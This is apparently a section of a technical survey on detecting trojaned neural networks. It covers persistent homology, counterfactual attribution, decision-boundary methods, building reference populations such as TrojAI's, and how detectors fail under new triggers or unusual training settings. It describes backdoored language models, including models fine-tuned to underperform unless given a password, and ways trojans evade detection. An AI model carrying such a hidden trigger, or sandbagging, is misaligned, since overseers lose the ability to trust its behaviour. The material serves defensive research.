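It is usually easier to find out how a network handles an image by running it than by examining its weights. Several detectors from 2020 and 2021 run the suspect network on clean images and measure something that a trojan should change, such as which neurons become active together or how small a change to an image alters the answer. Researchers chose these measurements by hand, whereas MNTD learns its queries. The original tests used only image classifiers. Later tests make some of the methods look weaker.

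### Loops of correlated neurons

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks*, treat two neurons as connected if they tend to be active together, even if no weight links them directly. They run a set of inputs through the network, record each neuron's activity on every input, and calculate the correlation $\rho_{ij}$ between each pair. The distance between two neurons is $w_{ij} = 1-\rho_{ij}$, so strongly correlated neurons are close together.

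Persistent homology summarises the shape of the resulting graph. It starts with separate neurons and raises a threshold $t$, joining two neurons with an edge once their distance is at most $t$ and filling in a triangle once all three of its edges exist. As $t$ rises, separate pieces merge, and loops form and then fill in.

For example, four neurons A, B, C and D might lie in successive layers, one per layer. Their pairwise distances are 0.4 for AB and CD, 0.5 for BC, 0.6 for DA, 0.8 for AC and 0.9 for BD.

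| Threshold | New edges | Separate pieces | Open loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 4 | 0 |
| 0.4 | AB, CD | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | BC | 1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | DA | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | AC | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | BD | 1 | 0 |

A piece "dies" when it merges with another. Three pieces die here, at 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5, so the average death time is 0.43. The last piece never dies. The loop A–B–C–D is born at 0.6 and dies at 0.8, when the edge AC divides it into two filled triangles, so its persistence is 0.2, the difference between the two times.

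The edge DA, which connects the first layer to the last, creates the loop. If A and D were uncorrelated, their distance would be 1, and triangles would fill every loop as soon as it formed. Zheng and colleagues expect trojans to create shortcuts like DA. Neurons in an early layer respond to a small trigger, and the network's output depends heavily on them, so some neurons near the output should become active at the same time.

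To test this, they trained 70 clean and 70 trojaned ResNet18 networks on handwritten digits and ran them on data that included triggered images. In the trojaned networks, the pieces merged at smaller distances on average, and the most persistent loop lasted longer. Both differences were statistically significant. The evidence for shortcuts is weaker. Only about 10 of the 70 trojaned networks had clearly long shortcuts in their most persistent loops, so shortcuts may not be the main reason the topology differs.

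Because a defender has no triggered images, the actual detector takes a few clean images and makes many copies of each, changing one random pixel in every copy. It computes 12 topological features, including the average death time and the maximum persistence, and a small neural network learns to classify them. Zheng and colleagues prove that the number of inputs needed for a good estimate grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons. But their proof assumes that the inputs are independent, and near-identical copies of a few images don't meet that assumption.

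On four sets of 120 or 140 networks that classified digits or small photographs, the detector's AUC was between 0.89 and 0.97. None of the four other methods tested exceeded 0.81. On TrojAI's round 1, the detector's AUC was 0.87 for ResNet50 but 0.69 for DenseNet121.

### Later tests of topology

In *Be Persistent*, Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2024) applied the same topological analysis to eight kinds of trojan. They trained 70 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 for each kind, along with 70 clean ones, and averaged the persistence of each network's five most persistent loops. The last column below is a rough AUC for this feature alone, calculated from their figures assuming the values are normally distributed.

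| Networks | Mean persistence | Standard deviation | Approximate AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.099 | 0.025 | |
| WaNet (bends the image) | 0.108 | 0.036 | 0.58 |
| Blended trigger | 0.119 | 0.029 | 0.70 |
| BadNets (patch) | 0.176 | 0.032 | 0.97 |
| Label-consistent | 0.195 | 0.029 | 0.99 |

A label-consistent attack poisons images without giving them wrong labels. All eight trojans raised the average, but this feature would hardly help detect an image-bending trojan in a single network. Other topological features might do better.

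Persistent loops also appear in networks without trojans. Dolatabadi and colleagues trained 200 classifiers to recognise blonde hair in photographs of celebrities, where hair colour is correlated with gender. They trained 100 in the ordinary way and 100 with a method that reduces the resulting bias. Mean persistence was 0.138 in the first group and 0.088 in the second. They conclude that the loops reveal shortcut learning in general, meaning that a network relies on an easy clue, such as a trojan's trigger, instead of learning the intended task.

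The direction of the effect can also depend on the architecture. Dolatabadi and colleagues trained networks on "unlearnable" images, which contain faint noise meant to stop others from training on them. All six kinds of noise raised the average persistence in ResNet-18, but four of them lowered it in DenseNet-121. A detector trained on one architecture to flag high persistence could therefore misclassify networks with another architecture.

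Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2025) later applied related ideas to language models in *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, computing persistent homology for six models with 3.8 billion to 70 billion parameters. Each point in their analysis is the model's internal response to one prompt, rather than a neuron. Prompts that contained an attack produced fewer loops, which formed later and lasted longer. They report the same pattern in two models they had fine-tuned to underperform unless the prompt contained a password. However, their method distinguishes groups of prompts, not clean models from trojaned ones, and it needs examples of the attack. Topology also wasn't necessary in at least one of the models, where a simple linear method classified individual prompts with at least 99.5% accuracy.

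Two other detectors analyze activations without using persistent homology. *TEN-GUARD* (2024) breaks down the activations of many networks into shared components and trains a classifier on the result. AttenTD, described in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026), looks for words that draw a BERT language model's attention away from the rest of the sentence.

### Exciting the suspicious neurons

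A more direct approach is to find and activate the neurons that respond to the trigger. Sikka, Sur and colleagues (2020) call these ghost neurons in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions*. They expect to find only a few, because training a network to recognize a trigger despite small changes in its appearance should concentrate the trigger's effect. They also observed that ghost neurons respond to ordinary features of the target class, so clean images are enough to find them.

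The method considers each class $k$ as a possible target. It calculates how much each neuron in the second-to-last layer contributes to the score of class $k$, averaged over the clean images:

$$\alpha_k^z = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{X}} \mathrm{Attr}(f(x), k, z)$$

$\mathcal{X}$ is the set of clean images, $z$ is the neuron, and $\mathrm{Attr}$ is an attribution method, which divides a score among the neurons that produced it. One such method multiplies the neuron's activity by the gradient of the score. The attribution is counterfactual because it explains the score of class $k$ even when the network chose another class.

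The detector then ranks the neurons by $\alpha_k^z$ and excites them in that order, setting each to twice the highest activity in the layer. After each step, it records the network's accuracy on the clean images. Suppose the highest activity is 5, so each excited neuron is set to 10. If a ghost neuron's weight for the target class exceeds its weight for the correct class by 0.8, exciting it gives the target class an extra lead of 8 points, which may be enough to change most answers. In a clean network where the difference is only 0.1 per neuron, the same lead requires eight neurons. So accuracy should fall sharply in a trojaned network when $k$ is the real target, and more gradually in a clean one.

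This gives one accuracy curve per class, so the number of curves varies between networks. An ordinary classifier needs a fixed number of inputs, and it might also attach meaning to the arbitrary order of the classes. Sikka and colleagues avoid both problems with a set encoder. One small network turns each curve into a list of features, and max-pooling keeps the highest value of each feature across all the curves. For example, the lists (0.1, 0.9), (0.8, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.1) become (0.8, 0.9) in any order, and adding more classes doesn't make the result longer. Max-pooling also suits trojan detection because a single abnormal class can be enough to reveal a trojan.

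The main version had an AUC of 0.95 on 810 digit recognisers and 0.89 on the 1,000 networks of TrojAI's round 1. The AUC fell to 0.75 in round 2, which had 1,104 networks with 23 architectures, and to 0.72 on the 1,008 networks of round 3. To investigate the drop, Sikka and colleagues tested a slightly different version on subsets of round 2. Its AUC was 0.95 when the trigger worked on every class, 0.63 when it worked on two, and 0.55 when it worked on one. It was 0.83 for polygon triggers and 0.65 for filters that change the whole image. Round 1 was a much easier test because all its trojans had polygon triggers that worked on every class.

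### Cassandra and the distance to the decision boundary

A network's decision boundaries separate the images it assigns to different classes. Poisoning has to move these boundaries to make a trigger work, and it might leave ordinary images closer to them. *Cassandra* (Zhang, Mian and colleagues, 2020) looks for this effect with universal adversarial perturbations, which are single faint patterns of noise that each change the network's answer on most images when added to them.

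Cassandra computes such patterns from clean images and the network's gradients, aiming to fool it on at least 80% of the images. One kind limits the largest change to any pixel, and the other limits the overall size of the change. For each, the detector collects features from the whole pattern and from the 50×50-pixel window where the noise is strongest, which may reflect the trigger's shape. It also calculates the attack difficulty

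$$\gamma = \frac{E}{S}$$

where $E$ is the sum of the absolute changes to the pixels and $S$ is the share of images on which the pattern fools the network. A pattern with $E = 800$ that fools 80% of the time has a difficulty of 1,000. A trojaned network should be easier to fool, so its $\gamma$ should be lower. A classifier receives 3,074 numbers in all and averages its verdict over ten batches of images.

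The detector's accuracy was 94.4% on digit recognisers, 92.5% on 200 networks from TrojAI's practice round and 92.0% on the 1,000 networks of round 1. When Zhang and colleagues trained it on digit recognisers with one trigger shape and tested it on those with another, it was still at least 90% accurate. In June 2020, it had the best AUC on the practice round's leaderboard, 0.98.

Cassandra did much worse on more varied networks. When Sikka and colleagues tested it, its AUC was 0.88 in round 1, 0.59 in round 2 and 0.71 in round 3. The code wasn't public, so they wrote their own version, replacing the original method of generating noise with a faster one. That could account for part of the drop, but their version worked well on simpler networks, reaching 0.97 on digits.

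### Odyssey and its 3,460 networks

Edraki, Karim and colleagues (2020) asked in *Odyssey* whether all trojans affect decision boundaries in the same way. They built Odysseus, a set of 3,460 networks, about half of them clean, with more than 1,000 each for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The triggers are colour filters and 47 patterns placed in random positions, and 15% to 20% of the training images for the trojaned networks were poisoned. Some trojans send every class to a single target (many-to-one), some give each class a different target (many-to-many), and some mix the two.

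The researchers first measured each network's margin, the average distance from a clean image to the nearest decision boundary. For a two-class linear classifier, this distance is $|w^\top x + b|/\|w\|$. With $w = (3,4)$, $b = 0$ and $x = (2,1)$, it is $10/5 = 2$. For a neural network, they approximated the boundary with a flat surface, moved the image towards it, and repeated this until the answer changed. These are the average margins:

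| Networks | Clean | Many-to-one | Many-to-many | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI practice round | 5.73 | 3.44 | | |
| MNIST | 1.06 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.269 | 0.243 | 0.285 | 0.270 |

Many-to-one trojans reduced the margin every time, but many-to-many trojans increased it on two of the three Odysseus datasets. Trojans therefore do not always bring images closer to the boundary, and a detector that looked only for small margins would miss some of them.

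Edraki and colleagues also report that the shortest paths from different images to the decision boundary have more similar directions in trojaned networks than in clean networks. This fits a finding, cited by Reese and colleagues, that perturbations made for one image work more often on other images when the network is trojaned.

Their detector doesn't need a meta-classifier. It combines the shortest routes from a small batch of clean images to the decision boundary into one direction, then shifts the other clean images a fixed distance in that direction. If the network misclassifies more than a set share of the shifted images (half, in the Odysseus tests), the detector classifies it as trojaned. Its accuracy was 98.7% on CIFAR-10, 86.4% on MNIST and 85.3% on Fashion-MNIST. On TrojAI's networks, accuracy fell from 83.4% in round 1 to 73.0% in round 2 and 61.1% in round 3. The round 3 networks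 had been through adversarial training, which makes them harder to fool with small perturbations.

Comparisons with other detectors need some caution. Neural Cleanse classified 57.7% of the round 1 networks correctly in the *Odyssey* paper but 74.0% in the *Cassandra* paper, although the two papers share several authors. A large lead over Neural Cleanse may partly reflect how each group set up Neural Cleanse.

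### Data, gradients and computing time

All four methods need access to the network's internals and clean images suited to its task. MNTD needs neither for image tasks, and detectors based on weight statistics need no images.

| Method | Gradients | Labelled networks | Main computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topology | no | yes | about 28 seconds for 1,496 neurons, plus running the inputs |
| Counterfactual attribution | yes | yes | a ranking and an accuracy curve for every class |
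| Cassandra | yes | yes | about 560 seconds per network |
| Odyssey's detector | yes | only to set thresholds | repeated gradient steps on a batch of images |

The computation needed for topological features rises steeply with the number of neurons. The 1,496 neurons in Zheng and colleagues' timing test can form about 557 million triangles, and doubling the number of neurons would multiply the number of triangles by about eight. A detector for a large network would have to work with a sample of its neurons.

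A shortage of clean images can also limit these methods. Edraki and colleagues used 40 images per class to find the direction in their own networks, but could use only five per class in round 3. They think five were too few to find the right direction, and that this partly explains the 61.1%.

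## Building the reference population of clean and trojaned models

A meta-classifier learns whatever separates the two groups of networks in its reference population. If the trojaned networks are also less accurate or were trained for longer, it can learn those differences instead of anything about trojans. It will still get a high AUC on test networks made in the same way, so a high AUC alone doesn't show that it detects trojans.

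### How TrojAI made its networks

In the early image rounds, TrojAI's test team made training pictures by placing an object such as a traffic sign in front of a street photograph. For a trojaned network, the team added a trigger, often a coloured polygon, to some pictures and changed their labels. Reese and colleagues report that one network could contain up to four triggers. For example, a red polygon might turn class 2 into class 3, while a blue one turned it into class 4.

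Some triggers worked only on one class of object, in one place (such as the bottom left of the sign) or in one colour. To teach a network such a condition, the team also added triggers that didn't meet it and left the labels on those images correct. Otherwise the network might have learned to assign any image with a polygon to the target class.

The other kinds of network needed different methods:

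- **Object detectors:** the trigger could delete, add, move or relabel the box that a detector draws around an object. In one example, the detector misses a zebra with a patch on it but finds all the others.
- **Malware detectors:** the team changed between 3 and 30 influential features of harmless PDF files, kept the "harmless" label, and discarded any altered file that couldn't exist as a real PDF.
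- **Game-playing agents:** an agent crossing a grid earned its reward for reaching a goal, but for walking into lava when the trigger was present. The first trigger altered the numbers the agent received as input. A later one was a cross of five lava squares, which could occur in the game itself.

The first trojans in large language models were too easy to find because the team had fine-tuned the models on fixed trigger phrases with fixed responses, and the models memorised the phrases. Given the word "mercury", one model would always continue with "laboratory thermometer", the rest of its trigger. A detector could look for suspiciously well-memorised phrases, but this wouldn't help against a trojan with a less rigid response. For a later round, the team used a Llama model to write more varied poisoned answers. The resulting model answered the user's question correctly and then advertised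 a fictional product, often one it had made up to suit the question.

The team trained networks from scratch whenever it could, so that clean networks would differ widely from one another. It started from pretrained models for object detectors and large language models, where training from scratch cost too much. Because a shared starting point makes trojans easier to detect, good results on these networks may not carry over to a suspect network whose starting point the defender doesn't have.

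The number of labelled networks fell over the years, while the networks mostly grew:

| Round | Labelled networks | Withheld networks | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 1,000 | 200 | 0.10 GB |
| Sentiment, March 2021 | 1,656 | 1,008 | 0.01 GB |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 288 | 432 | 0.15 GB |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 120 | 240 | 0.57 GB |
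| Large language models, April 2024 | 12 | 12 | 12.7 GB |
| Large language models, October 2024 | 11 | 136 | 2.2 GB |

### Which networks were good enough

A network had to be accurate enough on clean data to enter a round, and a trojaned network also needed a high enough attack success rate. The accuracy requirement made it harder for detectors to succeed by spotting badly trained networks. The attack success requirement excluded networks that hadn't learned the trojan and would have been labeled "trojaned" despite behaving like clean ones. It also made the rounds less informative about weak trojans, which work only some of the time.

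The team trained far more networks than it used. Reese and colleagues count 19,264 networks in the rounds and 28,235 left over. The March 2021 sentiment round used 2,664 networks and left 15,464 unused. Some of the leftovers had failed the accuracy rule and others were extras, so these figures don't give a failure rate. They do show that building a population can require training many more networks than end up in it.

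### Differences that have nothing to do with the trojan

Suppose a defender trains clean networks for 10 epochs (passes through the training data) and trojaned ones for 15, because the trojans take longer to learn. Weights often grow during training, so the clean networks might end up with a weight norm of about 20 and the trojaned ones with about 23. A meta-classifier with a cut-off of 21.5 would separate them perfectly. It would also classify held-out networks perfectly, because the defender made those the same way.

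The detector has learned to distinguish networks by how long they trained, so it flags a clean network that trained for 30 epochs and has a norm of 27, but passes a trojaned network that trained for 8 epochs and has a norm of 19.

The usual remedy is matched training, in which the defender gives both groups the same architecture, clean data, optimiser and number of epochs, and draws their initial weights in the same way. The detector then can't infer the label from the number of epochs. The defender can also draw the number of epochs at random for each network, from the same range for both groups, which exposes the detector to how much clean networks vary with training length. A TrojAI team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts randomised the number of epochs, the random seed and the share of poisoned data when it made 110 language models, half of them trojaned, to test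 a detector.

Clean and trojaned shadow models trained for the same number of epochs can still receive different numbers of weight updates. In jumbo learning, the defender adds poisoned copies to the clean data, so a trojaned shadow model has between 5% and 50% more training examples than a clean one. Suppose there are 10,000 clean examples and the network updates its weights after every 100. Ten epochs take 1,000 updates for a clean network, but 1,500 for a trojaned one with 50% poisoning. Adding correctly labelled copies to the clean networks' data would fix this. If those copies also carried stickers, the detector couldn't succeed just by recognising networks that had seen stickers.

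It may be impossible to match clean and trojaned networks in every respect. A trojaned network has an extra task to learn, so it may be slightly less accurate after the same number of epochs. If it is trained until its accuracy catches up, the number of epochs will differ. In Xu and colleagues' tests, clean photograph classifiers were right 61.3% of the time and those with blended trojans 59.5%. The groups were better matched in Huster and colleagues' experiment with pictures of clothing. Their fully connected networks were 90% accurate and their convolutional ones 93%, with or without a trojan, so average accuracy couldn't have distinguished the trojaned networks from the clean ones.

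A simple check is to train a second classifier only on facts such as each network's accuracy and number of training epochs. If it can tell clean networks from trojaned ones, the main detector's score is suspect.

### How many networks, and what they cost

Xu and colleagues trained 2,048 clean and 2,048 trojaned shadow models for each task. For digit recognition, each shadow model took about 12 seconds to train on one graphics card and the meta-classifier took 125 seconds, which comes to about 14 hours in total. Their method, MNTD, could then test a suspect network in 2.6 milliseconds. Neural Cleanse needs no preparation but took 57 seconds per network, so MNTD takes less time overall only if the defender tests more than about 860 networks. The defender also has to repeat MNTD's preparation for every new task, so Neural Cleanse is faster for checking a single downloaded network.

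MNTD still worked well with a smaller population of 128 clean and 128 trojaned networks, which reduces the preparation to under an hour and the break-even point to about 56 suspect networks. Huster and colleagues' classifier of sorted weights needed only 20 to about 50 networks in total.

More training networks help, with diminishing returns. Reese and colleagues report that the accuracy of TopoTrigger, a detector that classifies reconstructed triggers, rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in training networks. Variety also matters. Rounds 10 and 13 both involved object detection and had similar numbers of networks, but round 10 had only two architectures and one dataset. Reese and colleagues say this lack of variety favoured meta-classifiers. Huster and colleagues' method did well in round 10 but failed in the more varied round 13.

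For language models, the cost depends mainly on whether the defender fine-tunes an existing model or trains one from scratch. A common estimate is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). Assume a model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned in full on 20 million tokens:

$$6 \times (7\times10^9) \times (2\times10^7) = 8.4\times10^{17}\ \text{operations}$$

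If a processor sustains $2\times10^{14}$ operations per second, that takes 4,200 seconds, or 70 minutes. Each model also occupies 14 GB at two bytes per parameter. The table compares this with Xu and colleagues' digit recognisers and excludes the time to train the meta-classifier.

| Networks in the population | Digit recognisers | Fine-tuned language models | Storage for the language models |
|---|---|---|---|
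| 4,096 | 14 hours | 199 processor-days | 57 TB |
| 256 | 51 minutes | 12 processor-days | 3.6 TB |
| 50 | 10 minutes | 2.4 processor-days | 0.7 TB |

A well-funded laboratory could build even the largest of these populations, and LoRA adapters would greatly reduce the storage needed. But the table covers only one base model and one training recipe. Five base models with four kinds of trojan each would multiply the totals by 20 if every combination needed its own population.

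Training one language model from scratch on 2 trillion tokens takes 100,000 times as much computation as fine-tuning one on 20 million, and about 24 times as much as fine-tuning all 4,096 models. Reference populations of language models will therefore consist almost entirely of fine-tuned models. These can provide a detector with examples of trojans added during fine-tuning, but it's much less clear that they can represent trojans acquired during a model's original training.

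### Learning from clean networks alone

A defender could avoid guessing what trojans look like by training only on clean networks and flagging anything unusual. Xu and colleagues tried this with a one-class version of MNTD. If $s_i$ is the meta-classifier's score for clean shadow model $i$, training minimises

$$\frac{1}{2}\,\ell_2(\theta) + \frac{1}{\nu m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max(0,\;\rho-s_i) - \rho$$

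over the meta-classifier's weights $\theta$, the queries and a pass mark $\rho$. The first term keeps the weights small. The last term raises the pass mark, while the middle one penalises clean models that fall below it, with $\nu$ setting how heavily. If $\rho$ is 2 and three clean models score 2.5, 2.1 and 1.8, only the third adds a penalty, of 0.2 before weighting. A suspect network that scores well below the pass mark counts as trojaned.

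The method's AUC varied widely with the task and the kind of trojan. It was above 0.99 for blended trojans in the electricity models, between 0.85 and 0.88 for speech, and no better than chance for film reviews. In digit recognisers, it was no better than chance for blended trojans, 0.62 for patch trojans, and 0.97 for trojans that shifted every class to the next.

Xu and colleagues leave the explanation to future work. One possibility is that the training rewards queries on which clean models give similar answers, whether or not those queries expose trojans. Such a query might be an ordinary picture of a 3, for which a trojaned model may well give the same answer as the clean ones.

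*Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) compares how often each class appears in an object detector's raw predictions, before overlapping boxes are removed, with a reference distribution based on the training data. It flags the model if the two differ too much. This needs only a few clean samples and no trojaned models. The method relies on poisoning to change how readily the model predicts each class, which an attacker might prevent by keeping the classes balanced.

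*BackFlush* (2026) compares a suspect language model with one clean baseline. It begins training a new trojan into both models and measures their initial losses. The idea is that a model which already links a trigger to a malicious output will learn another such link more easily, so its loss should start lower. But one clean model can't show how much clean models differ. If the baseline has a loss of 4.0 and the suspect 3.6, the gap might come from a trojan or from harmless fine-tuning. Choosing a sensible threshold requires several clean models, preferably fine-tuned in different ways.

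### Making a clean reference from the suspect

Distillation could provide a reference when the defender has no clean version of the suspect network. A student network learns to copy the probabilities that the suspect network, the teacher, gives for a set of images. *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (2022) uses this to remove trojans. The images contain no trigger, so the teacher's trojan stays inactive and the student has little chance to learn it. The images don't need labels, and even images from outside the teacher's classes can be useful.

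To detect a trojan, a defender could train several students and compare the suspect with them. The comparison would have to use the weights or artificial inputs, because the students are trained to agree with the suspect on clean images. A clean network also differs somewhat from its students, so the defender would have to repeat the procedure on some known clean networks to get a baseline, but wouldn't need any trojaned ones.

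The comparison would fail if the students inherited the trojan. According to *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (2024), classic trojans generally don't survive distillation, but attackers have optimised triggers so that the trojan passes from teacher to student.

### Public collections

Researchers don't always have to train their own networks. The main public collections are:

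- **TrojAI's rounds:** the labelled training networks are public, and for some rounds, such as round 9, so are the networks that NIST originally withheld.
- **TrojAI's leftovers:** NIST released these separately in 2025. It warns that they may be poorly trained and advises users to check the information supplied with each one. Anyone who mixes them with networks from the rounds risks creating exactly the differences in accuracy that the admission rules were meant to prevent.
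- **The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge:** all the detection networks are public, but only the 1,000 training networks have public labels.

MLDS and Odysseus are other research collections. There are far fewer large language models to choose from. TrojAI's two LLM detection rounds supplied 23 labelled models in total, and a round on removing trojans supplied two more. Reese and colleagues also describe BackdoorLLM, a public repository with a standard procedure for training and testing trojaned language models, which defenders could use to build a larger population.

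## Performance on unseen attacks, training settings and architectures

A reference population contains only the kinds of network that the defender thought of and had the resources to train. A suspect network may differ from all of them in its type of trigger, the method used to plant the trojan, its training settings, its architecture or its task. Researchers have tested each of these differences, and detectors have performed much better on new types of trigger than on new training settings.

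### New triggers and targets

Xu and colleagues tested MNTD on five trigger shapes that were missing from its training. The patches in its shadow models covered at most 5×5 pixels, while the new shapes changed many more. For each shape they trained 256 trojaned networks, filling the shape with random pixel values. These are the AUCs:

| Trigger shape | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0.97 | 0.89 |
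| Corners | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Diagonal | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Heart | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Watermark | 1.00 | 0.97 |

On patches like those used in training, MNTD had scored 1.00 for digits and 0.92 for photographs. Its scores on the new shapes were therefore very little lower, and on photographs they were mostly higher, perhaps because a larger trigger leaves a clearer trace. But the new shapes differ less from the training triggers than they appear to. The jumbo formula can express all of them with a suitable mask, and they fall between the small squares and the whole-image triggers used in about a fifth of the trojaned shadow models.

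All-to-all trojans, which shift every class to the next one, are a harder test because the formula allows only one target class. MNTD's AUC was still 1.00 on digits, 0.99 on photographs and 1.00 on electricity use. Neural Cleanse, which looks for a single target class, scored 0.51 on digits and 0.52 on photographs. (Xu and colleagues left out speech and film reviews, where the attack itself rarely worked.)

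The litmus patterns performed less well when the trigger size changed. Five patterns tuned on traffic-sign networks with 7×7 triggers had an AUC of 0.83 on networks with 5×5 triggers, and the reverse test gave 0.80. In the main traffic-sign tests, five patterns had scored 0.88 on VGG networks and 0.96 on ResNets. MNTD's shadow models had patches of several sizes, which may be why it was less sensitive to trigger size.

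Huster and colleagues ran a similar test on their linear weight classifier, using their 400 networks trained on pictures of clothing. Some of these networks had a checkerboard trigger, which makes a small total change to the image, and others had a watermark, which changes no pixel by much. They trained the classifier on networks with one trigger and tested it on networks with the other, using separate clean networks for training and testing.

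| Network | Trigger in training | Trigger in testing | AUC, unsorted weights | AUC, sorted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | watermark | checkerboard | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Convolutional | watermark | checkerboard | 0.45 | 0.97 |
| Fully connected | checkerboard | watermark | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Convolutional | checkerboard | watermark | 0.47 | 0.99 |

The unsorted version did very badly on these networks even when the trigger was familiar, so its scores are of little use for judging performance on new triggers. With sorting, only one of the four combinations scored much below the 0.95 that the classifier had reached on familiar triggers. This is encouraging for a method that uses no information about triggers, but the test covered only two triggers, and the networks had the same task and presumably much the same training.

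### Trojans planted by other methods

The trojans in MNTD's shadow models all came from poisoned training data, so Xu and colleagues tested MNTD on two attacks that don't alter the original training data.

In a parameter attack, the attacker has a trained network but not its training data. They choose the trigger's shape and position, and an algorithm fills in a pattern that strongly affects that network. They then reconstruct plausible inputs from the network, add the trigger to them, and retrain the network to misbehave when the trigger is present. In a latent attack, the attacker releases a network that shows no malicious behaviour until someone fine-tunes it for a task the attacker has anticipated.

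| Attack | Data | MNTD | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter | digits | 1.00 | ≤0.50 |
| Parameter | photographs | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Latent | digits | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Latent | photographs | 0.93 | 0.84 |

Xu and colleagues point out that the latent attack appeared after they first proposed MNTD, so they couldn't have designed the detector around it. However, before testing, they fine-tuned both the suspect networks and the shadow models for the user's task, which a defender who knew the task could also do.

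Both attacks still insert the trojan by training the network on triggered inputs. The results therefore support transfer from one training procedure to another, but they don't cover attackers who edit a few weights directly, as Faisal's AI agents did.

### Unusual training settings

An attacker also decides how intensively to train the network on the poisoned examples. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) found that this choice alone can make good detectors fail. They propose varying training intensity to stress-test detectors, because benchmarks normally use default settings that make training efficient and the trojan reliable.

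They planted trojans in RoBERTa-base, a small language model, which they fine-tuned to classify either film reviews (the SST-2 dataset) or hate speech (HSOL). The trigger was a rare word, a natural sentence or an uncommon sentence structure. Each combination came in three versions:

| Training | Poisoned share | Learning rate | When training stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 3% | 0.00001 | once the trigger worked 70% of the time |
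| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | at epoch 200 |
| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | once the trigger worked 70% of the time |

All the versions were between 91% and 95% accurate on clean text, so an ordinary accuracy test wouldn't have detected them. Aggressive training produced an attack success rate of 100% in five of the six combinations of dataset and trigger. Conservative training produced rates of between 74% and 91%.

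Yan and colleagues tested two trigger-inversion detectors, PICCOLO and DBS, and a meta-classifier based on the winning entry in the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge. The meta-classifier is a random forest whose inputs are the minimum, maximum, median, mean and standard deviation of each layer's weights. They trained it on 80 models and tuned it on another 20. Half of these 100 models were trojaned, and all were made with TrojAI's default settings. On 140 sentiment models from TrojAI's round 9, the detectors worked reasonably well. The meta-classifier detected 69% of the trojaned models and passed all the clean ones, while PICCOLO detected 81% of the trojaned models and passed 96% of the clean ones.

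Two datasets, three triggers and three detectors gave 18 comparisons. Aggressive and conservative training each made the trojans harder to detect than moderate training did in 12 of them. Detection rates sometimes had little room to fall, since PICCOLO caught almost none of the moderately trained models on SST-2. The largest drop was in the meta-classifier's detection rate on hate-speech models, which fell from 100% to 0%.

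The detectors failed for different reasons. Aggressive training changed the weights so much that the meta-classifier's features no longer resembled those of any trojaned model in its reference population. A random forest handles such models poorly. Suppose the largest weight in some layer is usually about 1.00 in clean models and 0.98 in trojaned ones, so a tree learns a cut-off of 0.99. If aggressive training pushes that weight to 1.10, the tree puts the model on the clean side, even though the weight is far from its usual value in both groups.

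Trigger inversion worked poorly on both the aggressively and the conservatively trained models. In the aggressively trained models, only the exact trigger worked. Nearby patterns had almost no effect, so the search had no useful gradient to follow. In the conservatively trained models, the search had gradients to follow, but even the true trigger was hard to recognize because its loss was high. In one example it was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after moderate training.

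The finding is worrying because some of these settings are close to the defaults. TrojAI's round 9 used learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.00004 and poisoned between 1% and 10% of the data. The aggressive learning rate was just above that range, and the conservative settings were at half the minimum. Training for 200 epochs was probably a bigger departure from the defaults.

The study has limits, some of which Yan and colleagues acknowledge. It used a single small model and only classification tasks, and it reported detection rates only for trojaned models. Without results for clean models trained just as aggressively, it isn't clear whether the meta-classifier's features had lost all information about the trojan or whether a different cut-off would have detected it.

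### The same pattern in TrojAI

TrojAI's test team looked for similar weaknesses in the detectors that teams had submitted. Reese and colleagues describe the method. For each successful detector, the analysts fitted a decision tree that predicted from a network's properties, such as its learning rate or number of classes, whether the detector would judge it correctly. They then measured how much each property contributed to the prediction. The analysis covers detectors of every kind, not only meta-classifiers. The table gives some of the larger differences in detection accuracy:

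| Round | Property | Easier networks | Harder networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, sentiment | epochs | under 94: 89% | 94 or more: 81% |
| 9, language | epochs | 26 or more: 97% | under 26: 84% |
| 10, object detection | learning rate | above 0.0000003: 85% | at or below: 68% |
| 11, image classification | number of classes | more than 15: 87% | fewer than 15: 76% |
| 13, object detection | epochs | under 51: 82% | 51 or more: 76% |
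| 22, Windows malware | learning rate | under 0.001: 61% | 0.001 or more: 50% |

Longer training made networks harder to classify in rounds 6 and 13 but easier in round 9. The learning rate also had opposite effects in rounds 10 and 22. Yan and colleagues found that either extreme of a setting can make detection harder, which helps explain these differences. A detector probably works best near the middle of the range of settings it was trained on.

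Accuracy also depended heavily on the type of trigger. In round 9, the selected detectors correctly classified only 32% of networks whose trigger was a phrase aimed at named-entity recognition (picking out names of people and places), compared with 86% of the other networks. The other networks include clean ones, so the gap isn't only due to the type of trigger. In round 11, image filters made trojans easier to detect, and accuracy was more than 20 points lower on trojaned networks without them. But Fields and colleagues had found filters harder to detect than polygons on earlier TrojAI networks. No type of trigger seems to be easy or hard for every detector.

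These are correlations, and the networks in a round differed in many ways at once. For example, a network might have needed more epochs because its trigger was hard to learn, and the trigger could then be the real reason for a detector's mistake. The analysts estimate that the properties they could control in round 4 allowed about 900 million different networks, but they had only around 300.

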